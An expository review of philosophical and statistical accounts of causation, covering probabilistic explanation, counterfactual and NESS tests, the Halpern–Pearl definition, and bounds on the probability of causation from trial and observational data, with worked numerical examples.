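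Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, accepted most of the criticisms but kept Hempel's requirement that an explanation must make its event probable. In his example, a coin's fairness explains why ten tosses produced at least one tail, an outcome with a probability of 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9 percent. On this view, the coin's fairness would not explain ten heads in a row.

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, described a truly random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. He thought it strange that Hempel's rule allows us to explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black, although the same process is responsible for both. The rule also prevents us from explaining why the wheel stopped at any particular place, since each has a chance of only 1 percent.

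Railton proposed that we explain a chance event by describing the mechanism that gave it the chance it had. For the decay of a uranium-238 nucleus, the explanation has four steps:

1. Derive from nuclear theory that every undisturbed nucleus of this kind has a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of decaying in a period of length t, where λ is a constant for uranium-238.
2. Establish that this was such a nucleus.
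3. Deduce the probability that it would decay in the period in question.
4. Add that it did decay.

Railton gives the average life of these nuclei as 6.5 billion years, so a given nucleus has about a 1 in 6.5 billion chance of decaying in a given year. The explanation does not show that the decay had to happen or was to be expected, and Railton thinks it shouldn't, since neither was true.

Railton's account applies only where the outcome is really a matter of chance. About 99 percent of people with infectious mononucleosis develop swollen lymph glands. If some unknown condition determines which patients don't, the 99 percent figure only records how often the symptom occurs, and Railton would not accept it as the basis of an explanation. Unknown conditions may well also determine who develops paresis, as well as most other events that doctors and courts have to explain. In such cases, a low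 probability mostly reflects what we don't know, and the remedy is to learn more about the case.

Papineau doubts that real chance events have causes at all. He describes a maze in which an indeterministic coin decides three turns, and you succeed if at least two of them are to the right. You go right, left and then right. The first turn raised your chance of success from 50 to 75 percent, so it looks like a cause. But it led to success by way of the left turn, which cut the chance back to 50 percent. If the first turn caused the success, then either the left turn also caused it, which Papineau finds absurd, or the first turn caused it without acting through what came in between. He prefers to say that the turns caused changes in the chance of success, and that nothing caused the success itself. If heart attacks are a matter of chance in the same way, then smoking can cause a higher risk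 of a heart attack but never a heart attack. Papineau admits that this may seem unnatural, because people care much more about heart attacks than about their probabilities.

### What an average effect shows about one case

General findings are still evidence about particular cases. Sober proposes what he calls the Connecting Principle. If Harry smoked and then had a heart attack, the claim that his smoking caused it has more support the more strongly smoking causes heart attacks among people like him. Sober measures that strength by averaging over the groups:

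Σᵢ [P(E | C, Bᵢ) − P(E | not C, Bᵢ)] × P(Bᵢ)

where C is the cause, E is the effect and P(Bᵢ) is the share of the population in group Bᵢ.

This average can be negative for something that causes a good deal of harm. Take an invented drug that halves the risk of a heart attack, from 10 to 5 percent, in nine people out of ten, but raises it from 10 to 40 percent in everyone else. The average effect is

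0.9 × (0.05 − 0.10) + 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.10) = −0.015

Without the drug, 1,000 people would have about 100 heart attacks. With it they have about 85, and 40 of those are among the 100 people for whom it is dangerous. Only about 10 of those 100 people would have had a heart attack without the drug, so it causes at least 30 of the 85, although it prevents more than it causes. The manufacturer could truthfully say that the drug reduces heart attacks, but this would be a poor answer to a patient who had one after taking it.

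Sober's principle gives a sensible result here if we apply it properly. He says the relevant population is people who share all the person's known characteristics. If tests show that the patient belongs to the vulnerable tenth, we should use the increase of 30 percentage points instead of the overall average.

Simple comparisons between exposed and unexposed people can be even more misleading. Sober imagines that nearly all smokers exercise hard, and that exercise protects the heart so well that smokers have fewer heart attacks than non-smokers. If Harry smoked, exercised and ate a lot of cholesterol, smoking could still be the most likely cause of his heart attack, because smoking could be far more dangerous than cholesterol for people who exercise. To rule out smoking on general evidence alone, researchers would have to show that it never causes a heart attack in people like Harry, which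 an average effect of zero does not show.

A large average effect also doesn't establish what caused a particular event. Suppose two infected people arrive in a town that has never had their disease, and a resident later catches it. If one visitor is much more contagious than the other, then by Sober's principle that visitor is the more likely source. That is a reasonable guess, but the resident may have met only the other one. A record of whom the resident met would be more useful than a better estimate of how contagious each visitor was. Sober isn't sure that the principle is correct without further assumptions, and Papineau objects to using it to choose between smoking and cholesterol, because both or neither may have made a difference to Harry.

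## What does it mean to say that this event caused that one?

To say that aspirin cured Ann's headache seems to mean that the headache would not have gone away without the aspirin. David Hume gave this as a definition of a cause in 1748: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) suggests that he may have done so inadvertently. The definition fits badly with his main account, which was about regularities.

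The philosopher David Lewis turned the idea behind the but-for test into a theory in 1973. He said that to find out what would have happened without an event, we should consider the possible world most like ours that lacks the event. Earlier history stays the same, so if Ann had not taken the aspirin, she would still have had the same headache and tablets in the cupboard.

### When the but-for test gives the wrong answer

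Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match there, and either would have been enough to burn it down. With 1 for "happens" and 0 for "doesn't happen",

fire = max(lightning, match)

Suppose lightning and a lit match both set fire to a forest, and either alone would have burned it. The forest would still have burned without the match or without the lightning, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If the wood had been so wet that the fire needed both, the equation would be fire = min(lightning, match), and both would pass the test. The test therefore counts the match as a cause when it could not have started the fire alone, but not when it could have.

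Preemption is a harder case for the counterfactual test, which counts one event as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's, which was just as well aimed, flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw caused the shattering, but it fails the test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown. Calling both throws causes doesn't solve this, because Billy's rock never touched the bottle.

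Lewis handled some cases of this kind by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. Suppose Billy tells Suzy that he will break a neighbour's window, so she stays at home. If Billy had not been angry with the neighbour, Suzy would have thrown a rock herself. But once she is at home, the breakage depends on Billy's throw, and his throw depends on his anger. When both children throw, no such chain exists, because Billy's rock is still on its way when the bottle breaks.

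A natural reply is that Billy's rock would have broken the bottle slightly later, which would have been a different event. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this reply less attractive. Chemotherapy weakens a cancer patient's immune system, and he dies of pneumonia in February. Without the treatment, the cancer would have killed him in January. The chemotherapy seems to be a cause of his death even though it delayed his death, and we could easily change the story so that he would have died on the same day either way.

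### Conditions that are enough together

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed analyzing causes as parts of sets of conditions. Suppose a short circuit burns down a house. The short circuit is an essential part of a set of conditions that together are enough for a fire, including something flammable nearby and the lack of a working sprinkler. It isn't enough by itself, and it isn't necessary, because a dropped cigarette could have done the same. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

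For the short circuit to have caused this particular fire, Mackie also required that the other conditions in its sufficient set were present and that no other sufficient set was. This rules out both the lightning and the match as individual causes of the forest fire, because each belonged to a different sufficient set and both sets were present.

The legal scholar Richard Wright dropped this last requirement in 1985, building on the work of Hart and Honoré. Under his NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. The lightning, the dry wood and the oxygen were enough for a fire, and would not have been enough without the lightning. The match was necessary in the same way to a set made up of the match, the wood and the oxygen, so both the lightning and the match are causes.

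Wright also considered a woman who drinks poisoned tea but is shot dead by someone else before the poison takes effect. The poison is not a cause of her death, because the set of conditions for death by poisoning includes her being alive when it starts to work. Similarly, the set for Billy's throw includes the bottle being intact when his rock arrives. This approach gives the right answer, but it relies on knowing what belongs in each set. An accurate throw at a standing bottle guarantees that the bottle will be in pieces a second later, whoever breaks it. We exclude Billy's throw only because we know that a rock breaks a bottle by hitting it.

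### The Halpern–Pearl definition

A structural causal model can include that knowledge explicitly. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of token causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015) replaced it with a simpler version in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. As Halpern and Pass summarize the simpler version, a cause is something that passes the but-for test when we hold some other actual fact fixed.

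Let M be the model, u the values of the background factors, and φ the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. The cause and the outcome both happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
2. There is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, and some alternative value x′, such that φ fails if we change X to x′ while holding W at w: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
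3. X is minimal, so no part of it would meet the first two conditions by itself.

The sign ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in the model. The square brackets contain the changes we make, and ¬ means "not". If W is empty, condition 2 is the ordinary but-for test. X can stand for several events together, and condition 3 removes irrelevant ones. Without condition 3, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

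For the bottle, the model needs to include which rock hits:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws × (1 − Suzy hits)

bottle shatters = max(Suzy hits, Billy hits)

| Situation | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy hits | Billy hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, "Billy hits" held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
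| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails. In the third row, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw does not pass the same test, because we would have to hold "Suzy hits" at 0 when its actual value was 1. The third row describes a strange world, in which Billy throws perfectly at an intact bottle and still doesn't hit it. We use it only to isolate the route by which Suzy's throw had its effect.

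The earlier versions also let us imagine changes in other variables, such as Billy not throwing, which led to problems. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't fire, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unused gun was a cause of the prisoner's death, because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. Halpern's restriction to actual values rules this out.

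The new definition gives less neat results for the forest fire. The lightning and the match together are a cause, and each is only "part of a cause". If we add variables for whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, each becomes a cause on its own. But if we add only a variable for "match without lightning", the lightning is a cause and the match is not part of one.

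Halpern considers it an advantage that causal claims depend on the choice of variables, because that choice shows what we care about. But an arsonist's lawyer could also choose variables that favor the client. Halpern also says that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the best we can do is show that it is useful.

### Same equations, different verdicts

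Halpern and Hitchcock discuss pairs of stories that defeat any definition based on equations alone. In one story, an assassin poisons a drink and the victim dies. If he had not done it, a backup assassin would have:

backup poisons = 1 − assassin poisons

death = max(assassin poisons, backup poisons)

In the other, two bodyguards want to look as though they have foiled a poisoning. One puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and only then does his partner add the poison. The victim lives:

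drink free of poison = 1 − antidote

survival = max(antidote, drink free of poison)

The assassin and antidote cases have the same equations and the same actual values, apart from the names. If we hold the middle variable at 0, we find that the assassin caused the death and that the antidote caused the survival. Most people accept the first verdict but reject the second, because the antidote only neutralized a threat that would not have existed without it.

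Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are. A comparison counts only if the imagined world is at least as normal as the actual one. To count the antidote as a cause, we have to imagine a bodyguard who poisons the drink even though it contains no antidote. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) handles a similar story with the rule that the partner doesn't normally add poison unless the antidote is already there. By that rule, the comparison doesn't count, and the antidote is not a cause. For the assassin, we imagine a world in which nobody poisons the drink. That world is more normal than one with a murder, so the comparison counts.

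One could object that a backup assassin who is ready to act but does nothing is also behaving abnormally. The ranking needs a way to weigh different kinds of abnormality, and Halpern and Hitchcock leave it to philosophers and psychologists to decide which kinds should matter.

The ranking also lets one event be more of a cause than another, and it helps explain disagreements about causes. If a homeowner's flowers die in hot, dry weather while a neighbour neglects to water them, some philosophers count only the weather as a cause, and others also count the neighbour's neglect. They may agree on every equation but have different ideas of what is normal.

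An obvious objection is that this makes causation depend on norms. Suppose Byron promised to water Abigail's plant and Chris, another neighbour, made no promise. Neither waters it, and it dies. If only Byron's failure was a cause, then what caused the plant's death depends on who made a promise. The problem is worse in court, where judges want to know what the defendant caused before they decide whether to blame him. If causation depends on what he ought to have done, then in deciding what he caused they have already partly decided whether to blame him.

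Lewis would have said that both failures were causes and that people just find one more worth mentioning. This answer works well for the plant but not for the antidote, because people who deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival think it made no contribution, even as a background condition. In 2017, Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argued instead that the puzzling pairs come from badly chosen models. Halpern and Hitchcock maintain that the equations are a matter of objective fact once we have chosen suitable variables. On their account, norms therefore can't change what would have happened, though they can change what caused what.

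### Dependence and production

The philosopher Ned Hall argued in 2004 that no single definition fits every case because we have two concepts of causation, dependence and production. The but-for test captures dependence, while production requires a suitable process leading from cause to effect. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering doesn't depend on it. Hall's two concepts are much like Glennan's two ideas of a cause.

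One event can also depend on another without any process connecting them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, James Bond shoots down a missile over the Atlantic that was heading for a villain's compound, and the villain then launches a cyber attack on Europe's power grid. The attack depends on Bond's shot only because the missile would have prevented it.

Hall's view explains why theories based on physical processes account for preemption well but prevention poorly, while the reverse is true of theories based on counterfactuals. But production is less common than it seems. When Pam breaks a window with a catapult, she only releases a catch that was holding the arm back, which removes an obstacle to the rock's flight without pushing the rock. Hall can still say that the breakage depends on what Pam did.

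He has more trouble with a case in which Bond's boss, M, would have shot down the missile but goes home because Bond has promised to do it. The villain's survival doesn't depend on Bond, since M would have saved him, and no process runs from Bond to the villain. Yet many people would say that Bond saved the villain's life. Bond also counts as a cause of the villain's survival under Halpern's definition, because we can hold fixed the fact that M did not shoot.

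### Who decides what stays the same?

All the counterfactual accounts compare the actual world with an imagined one, and Dawid and Musio doubt that the facts alone can determine what the imagined one is like. They say Lewis's "most similar" world does not remove the difficulty, because we still have to decide which similarities matter.

Several American states sued tobacco companies for the extra cost of treating smokers. They argued that many lives would have been saved if the companies had revealed what they knew about the dangers. But people who gave up smoking would have lived longer, and their medical care might have cost more in the end. The states' claim seems to require comparing the actual world with a hypothetical one in which people were healthier but lived exactly as long. Dawid and Musio call the choice of what the two worlds share "a matter of imagination rather than science".

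They do not see how a structural causal model could accommodate this choice. Halpern's definition suggests a way, since it holds Billy's miss fixed even though the miss was an effect of Suzy's throw. A modeller could hold people's lifespans fixed in the same way. But the model can't settle whether a court should give the companies credit for the money that early deaths saved.

The same choice arises with chance events. Suppose you call heads and the coin lands tails. Would you have won if you had called tails? If the coin lands the same way in the imagined world as in the actual one, you would have. If the imagined world has a fresh toss, the probability is only 50 percent. Pearl's models keep every background factor the same, which gives the first answer. In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) developed a mathematical framework that lets the modeller choose how much the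 worlds share, from nothing to as much as possible. Some choices are better than others. If the coin was already in the air when you called, for example, it seems perverse to imagine a fresh toss. Dawid and Musio accept that knowing more about a case can reduce the ambiguity, but they don't accept that it can always remove it.

### Causes that the averages miss

The average causal effect and the probability of causation both compare Y(1) with Y(0), so they miss causes that had a backup. Suppose Suzy and Billy repeat their throws with 100 bottles. Every bottle breaks, and would have broken without Suzy. The average effect of her throws is 1 − 1 = 0, and the probability of causation is also 0, although her rocks broke all 100 bottles. An experiment that kept Suzy at home on randomly chosen days would also show an average effect of zero.

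Ann's friend Carla, who would have recovered with or without aspirin, may be a similar case. The aspirin may have relieved her headache after half an hour, when it would otherwise have lasted an hour and a half. Or the headache may have faded before the aspirin could work. Both possibilities give Y(1) = Y(0) = 1, because the trial records only whether the headache went within two hours. Recording the time of relief would distinguish them here, but not in a case where the backup cause would have worked just as fast.

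Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, try to combine Halpern's approach with probabilities. Their main example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects all women. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused a loan. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her because she is a woman. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, although her credit played no part in the decision. Under Halpern's definition, her gender is the cause, because a man who had not failed a credit check would have received the loan.

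In a more realistic version, the bank checks 20 percent of women and 90 percent of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. Men who fail the check still get a loan 5 percent of the time, and women who pass get one 90 percent of the time. The probability of causation is then 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for Alice's gender and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for her credit, which is four times as high.

Among applicants with bad credit, the average effect of gender is 0.045. This figure is the same for Alice as for Bob, a man the bank refused after he failed the check, so it can't be used to determine whether gender caused the outcome in Alice's case.

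The new method runs the model many times. Each time, it selects gender, credit or both as the suspected causes, and half the time it also holds the result of the credit check at its actual value. It then compares the outcome when the suspected causes keep their actual values with the outcome when they change. A factor scores highly if the loan is still refused in the first case but granted in the second.

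Holding the check result fixed matters most in the 70 percent of cases where the bank would check a man but not a woman. If we change only Alice's gender, she is checked and fails, which leaves her a 5 percent chance of a loan. If we also hold fixed that she did not fail a check, she is certain to get the loan.

| Suspected cause of Alice's refusal | Probability of causation | New score, nothing held fixed | New score, check result held fixed half the time |
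|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.045 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Credit | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.199 |

Credit still gets a substantial score, partly because the bank might have checked Alice. But about nine-tenths of that score comes from runs that also changed her gender. If we change only one factor at a time in the same model, gender's score is about four times credit's, instead of 1.3 times. So the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend checking whether the ranking stays the same under such changes.

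They prove that, under certain conditions, a factor's score is positive exactly when it is a cause by Halpern's definition. Their method also handles larger models because it samples the possible combinations of facts to hold fixed instead of searching them all. In their tests, the exhaustive search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while sampling continued past 70.

The method needs a complete causal model, which the bank's rules provide. Nobody has such a model for Ann's headache.

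## How much can population data say about one case?

We can use the trial's recovery rates, 30 percent with aspirin and 12 percent without, to put limits on the probability that the aspirin cured Ann's headache, even though nobody has a complete causal model of her headache.

The probability of causation, or PC, is the probability that someone who was exposed and had the outcome would not have had it without the exposure:

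PC = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

In *A Note on Causes of Effects*, Pearl calls this quantity the probability of necessity and uses it to interpret the legal phrase "but for". He notes that the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins interpreted the phrase the same way in 1988.

### From two recovery rates to a range

We assume for now that Ann responds to aspirin as the people in the trial did, and that her decision to take it was unrelated to how she would respond. Dawid and colleagues then sort people by their two potential outcomes. Let x be the unknown share of people who would recover with aspirin but not without it.

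| | Would not recover without aspirin | Would recover without aspirin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover with aspirin | x | 0.30 − x | 0.30 |
| Would not recover with aspirin | 0.88 − x | x − 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |

We know the totals from the trial, but not x. Since no share can be negative, x must be at least 0.18 and at most 0.30. Ann is in the top row, so her PC is x/0.30, which is between 0.6 and 1.

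At the lower end, aspirin never prolongs a headache, and 12 of every 30 recoveries would have happened anyway. At the upper end, aspirin caused all 30 recoveries, which means that the 12 percent who would recover without it are all like Ben, whose headache lasts longer if he takes a tablet.

The same reasoning works for any pair of risks:

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, P(Y = 0 | X = 0) / P(Y = 1 | X = 1))

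The risk ratio (RR) for the aspirin is 0.30/0.12 = 2.5. Climate scientists call 1 − 1/RR the fraction of attributable risk. Courts often look for a risk ratio above two because the probability of causation (PC) must then be more than one half. Here are the results for three invented exposures.

| Risk if exposed | Risk if unexposed | Risk ratio | Range for PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 1.5 | 0.33 to 1 |
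| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 to 1 |

The first two exposures have the same risk ratio but very different upper limits on the share of cases they could have caused. If nobody had the first exposure, 98 people in 100 would escape the outcome, so the exposure could have caused all three cases. If nobody had the second, only 40 in 100 would escape it, so the exposure can't have caused more than 40 of the 90 cases.

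The upper limit falls below 1 only if the two risks add up to more than 100 percent. For a rare disease they never do, so this calculation can sometimes show that an exposure probably caused a case, but it can't show that the exposure probably didn't cause it. A risk ratio below two therefore doesn't show that PC is below one half.

The third exposure has an average effect of zero. It may have no effect on anyone, in which case it caused none of the cases among exposed people. Or it may cause the outcome in half the population and prevent it in the other half, in which case it caused all of those cases. As with aspirin, no trial could distinguish these possibilities.

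The probability of causation (PC) can be very high even when the risk is tiny. Musio and Dawid (2023), in *Individual Causation with Biased Data*, describe two 20-year-old men, Sven and Anders. Sven is deciding whether to have a Covid vaccine and is worried about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. A Nordic study put his risk at about 3 in 10,000 if he is vaccinated. Anders developed myocarditis after having the same vaccine. Using the same study, Musio and Dawid estimate that the probability that the vaccine caused it is at least 0.97, which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 33. Sven could sensibly decide to have the vaccine even if he knew it had almost certainly caused Anders's illness.

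### Do the data apply to this person?

*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2018) sets out the assumptions we need to apply a study to Ann. Given what we know about her, the treated and untreated people in the study must be comparable with each other and with her. We must also know enough about her that her decision to take aspirin gives us no further information about how she would respond.

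Ann can accept the last condition more easily than anyone else, because she knows how bad her headache was. Someone who only saw her take the tablets might infer that the headache was severe and that she was less likely to recover with or without them. Dawid and colleagues treat PC as the probability a particular analyst assigns, so Ann and the onlooker could reasonably assign different values for the same headache.

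Getting this wrong can make the range more than slightly inaccurate. In an example from Musio and Dawid, a trait affects both who is exposed and how they respond. Suppose the trait is sex and half the population are women. Exposure raises women's risk from 20 to 80 percent but lowers men's from 80 to 20 percent, and 80 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men are exposed.

Of every 100 exposed people, 80 are women and 20 are men. The outcome occurs in 64 of the women and 4 of the men, or 68 percent overall, and it also occurs in 68 percent of the unexposed. An analyst who ignored sex would find a risk ratio of 1 and conclude that PC was between 0 and 0.47. But the exposure must have caused at least 48 of the 64 cases among exposed women, since only 16 of those 80 women would have had the outcome without it. The correct range for PC is therefore 48/68, or 0.71, to 1, which doesn't overlap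 with the first range.

### Assuming that the exposure never prevents the outcome

The simplest way to turn the range into a single number is to assume monotonicity, which means that the exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone. For aspirin, this would mean there are no people like Ben. The share x − 0.18 in the table is then zero, so x is 0.18 and Ann's PC is 0.6, the bottom of the range.

Epidemiologists often report 1 − 1/RR as the share of exposed cases that an exposure caused. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, point out that this figure equals the probability of causation (PC) only if there is no confounding and monotonicity holds, and that people who use it rarely state these assumptions. If there is no confounding but monotonicity fails, the figure is only a lower limit on PC.

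Monotonicity is the assumption that the exposure never prevents the outcome. A trial can refute it by showing that the outcome is less common in the exposed group, but can't confirm it, because nobody can see Ben's outcome both with and without the exposure. Tian and Pearl give a stricter test for when we also have data on people who chose whether to be exposed. If monotonicity holds, the rate of the outcome among these people must lie between the two rates in the trial. Monotonicity can still be false when the data pass this test, so we usually have to defend it with knowledge of how the exposure works, which is easier for an infection than for a drug.

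Monotonicity is less useful when the outcome is a quantity such as weight. In *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 4,642 births in Pennsylvania, focusing on babies who weighed at least 3,000 grams and whose mothers didn't smoke. After adjusting for the mothers' age, education and other characteristics, they estimated that between 6.3 and 14.3 percent of these babies would have weighed less than 2,500 grams if their mothers had smoked.

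Assuming that smoking never makes a baby heavier lowers the upper limit to 8.8 percent, but it doesn't give a single figure, because it leaves open how much lighter a given baby would have been if the mother had smoked. Chaoge and colleagues also tried replacing this assumption with another, that babies who would be relatively heavy if their mothers didn't smoke would tend to be relatively heavy if their mothers did. This is plausible, because a mother's general health affects the baby's weight in either case. Combined with a standard mathematical model of how closely the two weights are related, it gives a range of 6.3 to 9.7 percent.

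### Studies that start from the sick

Many studies of disease compare people who are already ill with people who aren't. In these case-control studies, the researchers decide how many of each to include, so they can't read the risk of disease directly from the results. But they can calculate an odds ratio, which is close to the risk ratio if the disease is rare.

Dawid and colleagues discuss a case-control study of benfluorex, a diabetes drug that French authorities withdrew after researchers linked it to heart valve disease. The study compared 27 patients who had unexplained valve disease with 54 people who didn't, and found an adjusted odds ratio of 17.1. If we treat that as a risk ratio free of confounding, the probability of causation (PC) is at least 0.94. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 3.5 to 83, so the lower limit could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.99. A study of more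 than a million diabetic patients found a risk ratio of only 3.1, which would make the lower limit 0.68. The limits on PC are therefore uncertain, and a small study can make them look much more precise than they are.

If the disease isn't rare, researchers can correct the calculation with an outside estimate of how common it is. Sui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling* for severe diarrhoea in young children in four African countries. Rotavirus was present in 752 of 4,266 sick children and 287 of 6,000 others. The researchers assumed that 8 percent of all children have the illness. Under that assumption, these counts imply a risk of about 24 percent with the virus and 7 percent without it, so the PC is at least 0.71.

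After adjusting for age, family wealth, water source and other factors, Sui and colleagues estimated a probability of causation (PC) of 0.74 for rotavirus and 0.41 for the parasite Cryptosporidium. These figures equal PC if neither infection ever prevents diarrhoea, and are lower limits otherwise. Treating the illness as rare would have given overestimates of 0.82 and 0.46.

### Learning more about people and processes

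We can also narrow the range by learning more about the people involved. In another example from Dawid and colleagues, 36 percent of people recover with a treatment and 18 percent without it, so PC is at least 0.5. Half of these people have some trait that matters:

| | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated | Range for PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 60% | 12% | 0.8 to 1 |
| Without the trait | 12% | 24% | 0 to 1 |

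Ann's PC is at least 0.8 if she has the trait, but the data place no limits on it if she doesn't. Data on the trait help even if nobody has tested her for it. If we treat 100 people with the trait and 100 without it, 60 of the first group and 12 of the second recover. The treatment must have cured at least 48 of the 60, so Ann's PC is at least 48/72, or 0.67. Without data on the trait, the lower limit is only 0.5, because the overall figures combine a large benefit to one group with apparent harm to the other.

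Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, developed a general method for narrowing such ranges by dividing people into groups, with no extra assumptions. The improvement can be modest. Deja (2026), in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation from combined experimental and observational data*, cites a breast cancer study of 192 patients that put limits on a related quantity, the share of all patients who would have the outcome with the treatment but not without it. Dividing the patients into groups lowered the upper limit from 23.7 to 16.8 percent but left the lower limit at zero.

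Measuring more traits soon leaves too few people in each group. Fifteen yes-or-no traits make 32,768 combinations. Deja describes a simulation with five million people each in the experimental and observational data, in which only 529 combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both. Deja proposes merging the combinations into a few groups of people who make similar choices and have similar outcomes. With 1,500 simulated people, this achieved 80 to 85 percent of the narrowing possible with all the traits.

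Knowing how the exposure works can lower the upper limit. Suppose aspirin relieves headaches only by reducing inflammation. Inflammation subsides in 25 percent of people who take it and 2.5 percent of people who don't. The headache goes away in 90 percent of people whose inflammation subsides and 10 percent of the others. These figures give the same recovery rates as before, 30 percent with aspirin and 12 percent without.

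Aspirin can now cure someone only by changing their inflammation, and only if that change matters to their headache. At most 25 percent of people have inflammation that subsides only with aspirin, and in at most 90 percent of them would this make the headache go. Aspirin might also keep inflammation going in up to 2.5 percent of people, and up to 10 percent of these might, oddly, recover only because it persisted. If the two steps are independent and unconfounded, aspirin therefore cures at most

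0.25 × 0.90 + 0.025 × 0.10 = 0.2275

of the population. Dividing by 0.30 gives an upper limit of 0.76 for Ann's PC instead of 1.

*New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Murtas, Dawid and Musio, 2016) extends this method to exposures that work partly through a known step and partly in other ways. In one of its examples, measuring the step reduced the upper limit on PC from 1 to 0.81. In another, the new formula gave an upper limit of 0.95, while ignoring the step gave 0.88, so the paper recommends calculating both and using the smaller. Measuring the step in the study never raises the lower limit, so it doesn't help a claimant who needs to show that PC is above one half.

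### Combining a trial with people's own choices

Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, the blog of Pearl's research group, discusses why data from outside a trial can add to what the trial shows about an individual's response. People's choices can be related to how they would fare, and a trial removes this information by assigning treatments at random.

Tian and Pearl worked out what we can learn by using both kinds of data. If people in the two studies come from the same population, PC is at least

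[P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

and at most

[P(Y(0) = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

or 0 and 1 where these formulas go outside that range. We estimate the terms with Y(0) from the people whom the trial assigned to no exposure, and the others from people who chose for themselves.

Their example is a lawsuit over a man who chose to take a drug and died.

| Deaths per 1,000 | With the drug | Without the drug |
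|---|---|---|
| Trial | 16 | 14 |
| People who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The manufacturer could point out that the drug hardly changed the death rate in the trial. The simpler formula, applied to the trial figures, puts PC between 0.125 and 1. Among people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, those who took it were much less likely to die. Together, the two sets of figures prove the case of the man's family, though neither seems to help it alone.

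Take 2,000 people, of whom 1,000 choose the drug and 1,000 don't. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 would die if nobody took it. But 28 of the people who avoid the drug die without it, so they account for all of those deaths. None of the people who choose the drug would have died without it. Two of them did die, so the drug killed both. The formula gives the same answer:

(0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1

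This result depends on very precise figures. If the trial's death rate without the drug were 14.5 per 1,000 instead of 14, there would be 29 deaths among the 2,000, and one of the two who died after choosing the drug might have died anyway. The lower limit on PC would then fall to 0.5, and at 15 per 1,000 it would fall to zero. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, chance alone typically shifts such a rate by three or four per 1,000, so only an enormous trial could establish that PC was close to 1.

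The two studies must also describe the same population, and people who volunteer for trials often differ from other patients. Deja recommends a design that avoids this problem by randomly assigning some people to a treatment and letting the rest choose. This design still requires that a treatment works equally well whether people choose it or are assigned to it, which may be false if getting the treatment they wanted makes people feel better.

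Tian and Pearl summarize what each kind of data can contribute under different assumptions:

| Assumptions | Trial only | Observational data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding, monotonicity | single value | single value | single value |
| No confounding | range | range | range |
| Monotonicity | nothing | nothing | single value |
| Neither | nothing | nothing | range |

If a person chose the exposure for reasons related to the outcome, even a perfect trial cannot by itself narrow the probability of causation (PC), which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The man in the lawsuit differed from the average person in the trial because people who chose the drug would hardly ever have died without it.

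### Two exposures in the same person

When a man who smoked and worked with asbestos develops lung cancer, there are two possible causes to consider instead of one. He has four potential outcomes, one for each combination of smoking and asbestos exposure, so there are 16 possible patterns instead of the four for a single exposure. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, only six patterns remain, but even then population data usually give only ranges for how common each is.

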